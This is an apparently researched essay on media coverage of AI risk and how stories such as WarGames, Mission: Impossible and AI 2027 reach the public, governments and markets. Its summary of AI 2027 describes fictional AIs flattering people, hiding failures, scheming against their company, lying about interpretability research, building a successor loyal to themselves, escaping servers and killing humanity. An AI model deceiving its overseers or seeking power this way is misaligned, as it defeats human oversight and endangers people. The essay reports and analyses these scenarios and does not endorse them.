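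*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model picked out 16,312 that reported some harm or risk and sorted them by type, and an article could count under several types. About half of these (50.6%) mentioned harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third (32.9%) mentioned legal harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Existential risks, which included human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24%, which is roughly 1,200 articles, or about 3% of the full collection.

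The figure is approximate. When Allaham and colleagues checked the model's labels on 1,060 summaries of harms, 14.6% were plainly wrong. They also couldn't collect most articles behind paywalls. A broader category would also give a larger figure. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers used a category that combines dangerous AI capabilities with ordinary malfunctions, and it appeared in 20% of American articles reporting harms. Those articles were mostly about unreliable systems and weak guardrails in left-leaning outlets, and about mass harm and extinction in right-leaning ones. In the 27-country sample, existential risk also appeared more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

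Coverage of AI risk has grown. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. These articles cover all sorts of risks from AI, not only catastrophe. Vicsek and colleagues found that AI coverage in the *Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* peaked in 2019, fell, then rose sharply in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. They analysed 208 articles from the year before the launch in detail. The tone was cautious rather than simply promotional, and most of the articles were about present uses of AI.

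How the tone changed afterwards is less clear. Some studies reviewed by Vicsek and colleagues found more emphasis on risks, while one preprint found that positive coverage still dominated. By 2024, existential risk was a regular topic. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* lists it among five fears in established American media, alongside disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms and environmental harm. But *Framing Generative AI* (2026), a study of *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, found that the two newspapers' reports on generative AI most often discussed its effects on society and the economy.

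Journalists get much of this material from the industry. For *An Industry-Led Debate*, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, followed six British outlets for eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's later summary, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures are from 2018. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who wrote the summary as the institute's director, agrees that there is "plenty of sensationalist coverage focused on killer robots", but he thinks the larger problem is that journalists repeat companies' claims about what their technology can do.

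For a more recent report, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, the media-monitoring firm Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia 13%. These figures fit the older finding, though Carma sells this kind of analysis and measured share of coverage, not the number of quotations. Vicsek and colleagues add that articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. But industry sources don't always reassure readers. In May 2023, heads of AI companies were among those who signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

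### What catastrophe headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of such warnings on 10,800 people. They took real headlines with their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the versions would differ in content but not in tone or political slant. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none.

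They ran the experiment three times in 2024, with new people each time:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be. In Study 2, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

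The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines in points on the rating scale. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would pass that test by chance, so they also calculated p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

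| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
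| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the other effects in the table should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, with an adjusted p-value just above 0.05. On its own, that result would worry me, but the effect disappeared in the larger Study 3, where the figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

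In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because catastrophe includes the end of humanity. Perhaps they didn't take the catastrophe literally, or perhaps both ratings were near the top of the scale.

Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments didn't measure the effect of reading such headlines for years. The control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading any bad news about AI. That might be why concern about immediate harms rose in Study 1.

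### Do catastrophe stories distract?

A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords similarly called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. However, the committee responsible did not rule out catastrophe.

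Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the claim that worrying about one danger from AI makes ordinary readers worry less about another. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, welcomes the result but objects to Hoes announcing it with the phrase "sci-fi doom". The post argues that if Hoes was biased, she was biased against the conclusion she reached.

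But the editors of *Nature* were also worried about policy, and a government's time and money are more limited than a reader's capacity for worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, takes the experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted from present risks, but says they leave open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

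*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the policy version into steps. In one form, talk of catastrophe makes AI sound powerful, this attracts hype and investment, and the investment draws attention away from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the fear didn't cause the investment. More investment also might not reduce attention to harm. The paper treats another form more sympathetically, in which technology executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. That could well distract from present harms, but the argument still needs evidence that talk of extinction gave the executives their influence.

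The content analyses give little support to the distraction claim in news coverage. Social harms appeared in half of the articles about harms and existential risk in 7%, so catastrophe had not crowded out other harms by late 2024. But we can't know what journalists would have written if nobody had talked about extinction.

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that catastrophe stories don't hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. They say concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

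### False balance, and whether AI has it

In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published the best-known measurement of false balance. They sampled articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. In about 53% of the articles they classified, journalists gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. Climate scientists were far less divided than that, so reporters who followed the normal fairness rule of giving both sides left readers with a wrong idea of what scientists thought.

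The Boykoffs could call this a bias because they could compare the coverage with a scientific consensus, but there is no similar consensus on AI. The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The median estimate was 5% on some versions of the question and 10% on another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, found that they broadly saw AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may not be able to control.

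These surveys are better evidence of how much AI researchers disagree than of how dangerous AI is. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer, and building image classifiers doesn't train someone to forecast the end of civilisation. Climate scientists could check their explanation of warming against a century of temperature records, but AI researchers have no comparable record for superintelligence.

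An editor can accurately report a median estimate of 5% as either "Most AI researchers think extinction unlikely" or "Typical AI researcher sees one-in-twenty chance of extinction". Whether a debate shows false balance therefore depends on the exact claim being debated. In the survey, the beliefs that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and that there is nothing to worry about are both minority views, so giving either one half the programme would overstate its support. But informed people disagree about whether the risk deserves serious attention, so giving both sides of that question plenty of time is accurate reporting.

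People who think AI catastrophe gets too much coverage usually say that the case for it is speculative. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes this objection to two prominent warnings from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that both depend on an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, and he disputes each step. On this view, a reporter who presents lethal misalignment as news leaves out most of the argument for it.

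*Big bang, low bar*, a direct reply to *Nature*'s editorial, makes the opposite complaint, that respected commentators dismiss the danger too easily. Its title refers to the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so showing that extinction is unlikely isn't enough to justify dropping the subject. Doubters can answer that anyone can invent a disaster, assign it a 1% chance and demand a hearing. The calculation is only as good as the reasons for the 1%. The two sides disagree about those reasons, and counting experts or minutes of airtime won't settle the disagreement.

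### Public concern over time

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has barely changed since, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The question doesn't mention catastrophe, so the answers don't distinguish people who fear for their jobs from people who fear extinction.

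Every day, a system run by the sociologist Jason Jones asks American adults a slightly different question, whether they support further development of AI. *Americans' Support for AI Development*, which covers roughly the first year from April 2024, reports modest support that was growing, and faster among Republicans than Democrats. An updated version of *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) reports that the system had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people by 31 May 2026. Support and concern can rise together, since many people want a technology developed and are also nervous about it.

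Coverage of AI surged in 2023, the same year as Pew's jump, and frightening news may have caused that jump. But people may instead have become worried after seeing what ChatGPT could do, since it came out at the end of November 2022 and millions had tried it by the following summer. Editors may also have printed more about AI because readers were already worried. All three explanations predict the same rise in both series. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that people's media habits predict their views of AI science much less well than their views of climate science, but this too is a correlation.

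More frequent polling is of limited help. Jones's figures work out at about 11 respondents a day, so researchers would have to pool several weeks of answers to detect a change after a particular event, and other events in those weeks could also affect the answers. The Hugging Face attack is also hard to study because almost everyone who knows about it learned of it from the news, so no group experienced the event without the coverage. Researchers could compare readers of Engadget's *Terminator* version with readers of The Media Line's plainer one, but those readers chose their own news. Only an experiment that assigns the articles at random could isolate the effect of the frame.

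## How stories reach governments and markets

Polls and experiments count everyone equally, but some people have far more power than others. A film that changes nobody's mind except the president's could still change the law. To show that this happened, a researcher would need evidence that the president watched the film, that it changed what the president thought, and that this change led to a decision that wouldn't have been made otherwise.

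The table follows five stories along this chain.

| Story | Audience | Evidence that it reached them | What followed | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* (1983) | President Reagan | Interviews and archive papers | A directive on computer security | Documented as far as an official review, inferred after that |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) | President Biden | An aide who watched it with him | An executive order on AI | Inferred from the aide's remark |
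| *AI 2027* (2025) | Vice President Vance | His own statement | No particular decision | None shown |
| "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" (2026) | Investors | Inferred from share prices | Shares fell | Inferred from the timing |
| "Europe 2031" (2026) | European politicians and diplomats | A newspaper report | Talk of European independence in technology | Reported, with no decision named |

### *WarGames* and the computer directive

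*WarGames* opened in the United States on 3 June 1983. Its teenage hero breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a third world war. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) used interviews with participants and papers from the Reagan Library to reconstruct the events that followed the film's release.

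President Reagan watched the film at Camp David the following night. That Wednesday, in a meeting with his advisers and 16 members of Congress about nuclear arms talks, he put down his index cards and told them the plot. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of telecommunications and computers.

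The best evidence that Reagan's question led to the directive is that Vessey gave the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who later became the directive's main author. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* dates the question to 8 June, but it takes the scene from Kaplan's book, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Government papers fit this account but don't prove it. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a file the CIA released in 2007, contains an early draft of the directive and a covering note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film. Its draft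 added computers, as one would expect if the film had influenced the policy. The CIA official who wrote the note thought this addition "significantly changes the scope".

Neither the draft nor the note mentions *WarGames*. Nor does the public text of the final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which gives advances in microelectronics as its reason. These omissions are only weak evidence against the film's influence, since a president would be unlikely to cite a film in a national security directive.

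But officials had other reasons to act. That summer, the FBI caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into real computers, including some at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. A House subcommittee also wanted better computer security. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, testified in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive matched the main thrust of the subcommittee's recommendations. Officials would probably have extended the 1977 rules to computers within a few years even if Reagan had not seen the film.

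The warning that *WarGames* gave the president came from an expert, and specialists had been trying to deliver it for 16 years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had written in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could get into a shared network. When the screenwriters asked him whether a boy could get into NORAD's computers by telephone, he told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open.

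Kaplan writes that NSDD-145 put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of securing every government, business and personal computer in the country. The public text is narrower. It gives the agency's director authority over government systems and directs the government to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies. The directive still alarmed Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who got Congress to pass a law overriding it.

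The government did not act on the film's other warning. In *WarGames*, the military gives a computer control of its missiles because human officers hesitated to launch them, and the computer can't tell a game from a war. Reagan's officials acted on the film's warning about break-ins, which their own experts already worried about. NSDD-145 covers people who intercept messages or break into systems, but not machines that make decisions.

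### Biden and the Entity

In 2023, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about." Fortune (2023) carried the AP article on 30 October, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI.

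This is good evidence that Biden watched the film, fair evidence that it bothered him, and weak evidence that it affected the order. Biden was discussing AI with campaigners in San Francisco in June, before the film came out in July. His science advisers devoted two meetings to the subject, and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed had become alarmed that spring and had invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, to the White House with two colleagues.

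The order's contents don't show whether the film influenced it either. The order required leading developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, and told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The Associated Press traces Biden's interest in labels to fake pictures he had seen of himself and his dog, and to software that can clone a voice from a three-second recording. In the film, the Entity imitates a man's voice to send the hero the wrong way, so the film could also have prompted that interest. But none of the documented steps towards the order depends on the film, whereas the history of NSDD-145 includes a question Reagan asked because of *WarGames*.

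### What happens in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was meant as a prediction, unlike the two films. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging.

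The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AIs to speed up its own research, with each model helping to build the next. The story measures the speedup with a multiplier, which compares the company's progress on algorithms (its methods for training and running models) with what people could do alone. If the multiplier is 10, the company makes as much progress in one week as people alone would make in ten.

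| Date in the story | Newest model | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code well if people manage it closely | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better and faster than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in 250,000 copies | Does most of the company's research | 10 |
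| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Is better than any human at AI research | 50 |

About half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and the other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed. Making algorithmic progress 10 times faster therefore speeds up overall progress only about 5.5 times, the average of 10 and 1.

China has far fewer chips. To catch up, its government begins in 2026 to merge the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the American president responds with cyberattacks. By August, China is two months behind. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, while China seeks an arms-control treaty without success.

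Meanwhile, the worry about misalignment described earlier comes true in the story. OpenBrain's models have become good at appearing honest. Their training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Only a small part rewards honesty, which the company can check only where there is a clear right answer. Agent-3 flatters people and covers up its failures. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, cares almost nothing for what humans want, and is willing to scheme against the company to get its way.

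Agent-4 then lies about research into how AI models work inside and designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. As TBPN Digest (2025) summarises it, researchers discover the deception, the public is outraged, and the people in charge must choose whether to slow down. The evidence is speculative, and China is only months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and the government puts its AIs to work everywhere. Once the AIs no longer need people, they kill them with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later work in 2026, summarise the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

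### The forecasts behind the story

Unlike films, *AI 2027* comes with research supplements. They forecast, among other things, when AI will code better than people, how quickly it will improve after that and what goals it might have. Its authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, and got comments from more than 100 readers.

The forecast for coding starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. At the faster rate, it would double six times in two years, taking a system from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks, or less than two working weeks. The story depends on AI that can do *years* of work by March 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues reach that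 date by assuming that the doublings will keep coming faster, so that assumption is probably the first to examine for anyone who doubts the date.

For the period after that, they estimate how long each step would take human researchers and then how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people alone six years would take three months if AI made the work 24 times faster, or a year if it made it 6 times faster. Nobody has observed such speedups, and the authors admit that the pace of 2027 could be five times slower or faster than in the story. That year's events might take five years, or about ten weeks.

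These supplements let critics dispute specific numbers, though they don't make the story true. In December 2025 the authors replaced one of the graphs because they had made a mistake in generating its curve.

Writing the story also produced ideas that couldn't have come from the numbers. Kokotajlo gave the writer Jasmine Sun an example in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. During one exercise, a player proposed using advanced AI to build a lie detector that works. This might make a treaty possible between two governments, because each could question the other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking it. In the same game, the president used the detector to test his own staff's loyalty, which set off a coup. The example shows how going through the future step by step can raise questions that a forecaster hadn't thought of, though it isn't evidence that such a machine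 will exist.

### The vice president's reading

In May 2025, Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). When they discussed AI, Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's scenario, which is strong evidence that it reached him.

Douthat also asked whether the United States might have to pause, and Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI. His answer dismayed some readers in the AI safety community, because the authors' main fear is that AI will escape everyone's control, and Vance seemed to have read their work as a warning about losing to China.

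Vance's reading has some basis in the story, which includes Chinese spies, a theft and a race that OpenBrain leads by only a few months. Officials in the story's White House also reason much as he did, and go on building more powerful AI because they think they will otherwise lose to China. The scenario predicted this reaction to the danger, and Vance then reacted the same way to the scenario. But it may not have changed his opinion. In February 2025, two months before it appeared, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

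Kokotajlo told Sun he was worried that companies would cite his story to raise money and cut corners on safety, saying "But China!" He admitted that the worry keeps him up at night. He argued that companies would find some other excuse if they didn't have this one, though that is a guess. He also argued that the public needs to know where it is heading, and compared keeping quiet to sitting on a bus that is driving towards a cliff and not mentioning it in case the driver speeds up.

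The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, thinks the scenario had a much larger effect. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he writes that the United States has built national policy around the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, is coming very soon. He says that many of the scenario's talking points have turned up in Washington, and that the podcasts the White House takes its cues from wouldn't let him reply.

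A policy that resembles a story may have come before it. The US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, long before *AI 2027*, and AI companies were predicting AGI independently of Kokotajlo. Marcus also calls such scenarios practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits Kokotajlo's fear about fundraising, but neither names an investor whom the story persuaded.

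### A fall in shares and a warning to Europe

Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* describes two scenarios from 2026 that used the dated format for other dangers. Citrini Research published one of them, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", in February. It is about white-collar unemployment and, according to Gizmodo, "caused stocks to dip".

Investors buy shares for the profits they expect, so a story that makes them expect lower profits can lower a share's price within hours, without a committee meeting or a law passing first. Investors don't even have to believe the story. If I think it is nonsense but expect you to sell because of it, I have a reason to sell first.

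Share prices move every day and financial journalists need a reason for each move, so a fall just after a story is published doesn't show that the story caused it. The evidence would be stronger if shares in the companies the story presents as threatened fell further than shares in similar companies, and if no other bad news about them came out at the same time. Even then, investors might have learned of a real risk from the story or merely been frightened by it. If the shares recovered quickly and nothing else had changed, fright would be the more likely explanation.

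"Europe 2031" appeared in June 2026. Its eight authors describe themselves as AI researchers, investors and people from think tanks. The story's heroine, Caroline, fails to persuade Europe to act in time. American and Chinese companies shut the continent out of advanced AI, hackers overwhelm its old defences, and the European Union faces probable collapse. Caroline ends up dependent on a billionaire friend, and her mother dies.

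Gizmodo cites a report in the *Guardian* that the story fed a "feverish discussion" of European independence in technology around the G7 talks. According to the report, members of the European Parliament had read the story, and it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. If so, it reached policymakers very quickly. But "informed" could mean that it changed a negotiator's position or only that someone mentioned it. European politicians had also been arguing about dependence on American technology for years.

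Neither story is about AI wiping out humanity. In "Europe 2031", which is almost the opposite of a call to slow down, Europeans suffer because they didn't take AI seriously enough. Anyone with a policy to promote, not only people who fear superintelligence, can therefore write a scenario with dated events in which neglecting that policy leads to ruin.

### Whether the ending came first

The Gizmodo writer, who has published a book of hypothetical scenarios, objects to speculative writing itself because it starts from an apocalyptic ending and "the writer works backwards", including only the steps that lead there. The writer says readers then take the result for a prediction, even if they are told not to. Some readers of the book asked its author for advice.

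Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order, without aiming for a particular ending. They wrote the period up to the middle of 2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then threw it all away and did it again. Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas *AI 2027* was his best guess at what would happen.

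This answers Gizmodo's version of the charge well, but it doesn't cover everything. On the second attempt, the authors already knew where the first had led. People who expect AI to escape control will also tend to find each step in that direction plausible, even if nobody plans the ending. And the authors say they wrote the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful ending, so for that branch, at least, they had a kind of ending in mind before they began.

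Whether a story's steps are plausible matters more than how someone wrote it. A general planning the defence of Taiwan may start by assuming an invasion and work backwards to find what would make it possible. The result can be useful as long as nobody mistakes it for an estimate of how likely an invasion is.

Marcus made that objection when the scenario came out. He called it a work of fiction and said the future was very unlikely to go exactly as described. Kokotajlo agrees that an exact match is unlikely. He told Sun that the chance of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small", as it is for any story with so much detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Kokotajlo still expects the real future to resemble the story in many ways, whereas Marcus thinks it might turn out nothing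 like it.

### Two endings and one policy

Critics also complain that the choice of endings steers readers toward favoring a slowdown, since everyone dies if OpenBrain races and people survive if it slows down. Sun reports a broader complaint, that people who write scenarios always frame them to advance their own goals.

AI 2027 states on its first page that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the goal is accuracy. The slowdown ending is also a poor advertisement for slowing down, because it leaves a handful of people in control of the world. Still, Kokotajlo does want to slow down. In the interview with Sun, he said our best hope was to get the bus driver to brake. A forecaster can favor a policy and still report his expectations honestly, but readers should know about that preference when they judge which branches he chose to write.

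The more serious problem is that superintelligence arrives in both endings, so a reader who compares them is choosing between outcomes that both assume the most disputed premise. A panel of doomers and boosters has the same fault if no one on it doubts the timetable. *AI 2027* has no ending in which these methods get no further than Agent-3 and OpenBrain has to explain the stall to its investors in 2028.

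Kokotajlo responds that he wants other people to write the missing branches. He and his colleagues offered prizes for alternative scenarios and got about 15 entries, most of them poor. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global government. He would especially like optimists at AI companies to explain, with dates, how they expect things to go well. This challenge is fair to optimists but less fair to people who expect progress to stall, because "the models stopped improving much" is a reasonable forecast that makes a dull story.

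The team later set out what it wants in "AI 2040: Plan A" (2026), in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement in AI, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes Larsen saying that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Publishing the recommendation separately makes it easier to distinguish from the forecast, but it also confirms what critics of the two endings suspected about the team's preference.

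### When the date slips

Marcus says "postponed" because Kokotajlo has changed his forecast. According to Marcus, Kokotajlo now agrees with him that AGI probably won't arrive this decade, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry that he had been "sold a bill of goods".

The authors had been changing their dates for some time. In July 2025, three months after publication, they added a note that their median forecast for AI that codes better than people was now a year and a half later. In November they added another near the top of the page, saying that 2027 had been only their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

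The most likely year for AGI to arrive can differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 30%. The total doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median. This forecaster could honestly write a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 while thinking it probably won't arrive by then.

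Readers had some excuse for missing this, since the year is in the title. Lifland says the story's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By the time the story came out, 2027 had become an early date, but the title stayed the same. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. A title saying that 2027 was the most likely year but the date would probably be later would have prevented the misunderstanding, but far fewer people would have read the story.

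A later predicted date for superintelligence doesn't always weaken the case for acting. Suppose two governments need four years to negotiate a treaty and build the means to check it. If they start in 2025, they will finish too late if superintelligence arrives in 2027, but with a year to spare if it arrives in 2030. The postponement gives them a reason to begin, though it could ruin an investor who has borrowed money on the expectation of AGI in 2027.

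An official who repeated the date to colleagues in 2025 will look foolish if it passes without the predicted events, and a footnote about medians won't prevent that. The official may then ignore the next warning, even if the evidence for it is better. Marcus concludes more broadly that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". That is also a forecast, with a deadline in January 2029, and it isn't shown to be right when another forecaster moves his own date.

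A warning whose date is postponed by a year every year is worthless, because nothing can ever count against it. The best protection is to include predictions about the years before the disaster, which readers can check first. Kokotajlo and colleagues described 2025 and 2026 in detail and said their forecasts for those years were much better grounded than the later ones. A scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 did well when checked this way. It anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though he says he also got plenty wrong.

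Readers can also compare the story's pace with real progress. The story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after its publication in April 2025. If real progress ran at two-thirds of that speed, it would take 48 months and reach superintelligence in April 2029. But this calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant. Most of the fast progress in the story happens in 2027, when AIs do the research, so the accuracy of its pace in the first two years is weak evidence about the part that frightens people.

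Events can also happen earlier than they do in the story. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could hack into servers and survive on its own if it escaped. The Hugging Face break-in came six months earlier, in July 2026, though it matches only loosely because OpenAI had told its agents to hack and Hugging Face stopped them. Whether someone counts it as a correct prediction therefore depends on how favorably they want to grade the scenario. Kokotajlo told Sun he expected 2027 to be "a mess" for this reason, with critics picking out whatever he had got wrong.

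The date in "AI 2040" is when superintelligence arrives if governments adopt its proposal, Plan A, "rather than in the next few years", as Rodriguez and Cox describe it. A reader who knows only the titles "AI 2027" and "AI 2040" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the same people have postponed their forecast by 13 years. If superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a treaty, that will count neither for nor against Plan A, because nobody will have tried it.

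## How online communities explain the stories to a wider public

Few people will read all of *AI 2027*, and fewer still its research supplements, but many more will watch a half-hour video about it or read a blogger's interpretation of a Tom Cruise film. The people who produce this material mostly belong to two overlapping communities. One gathers on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The other is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Sceptics also explain the stories, but reach very different conclusions.

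People who explain AI through a story usually start with one the audience already knows, then separate what it gets right from what was added for the plot. They then make a technical claim about real AI and suggest what to do next. For example, an explainer using *2001* might say that HAL's red eye and soothing voice are there for the audience, but that a computer with a mission to complete does have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and then recommend a book on the subject.

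### Sorting a film into sense and nonsense

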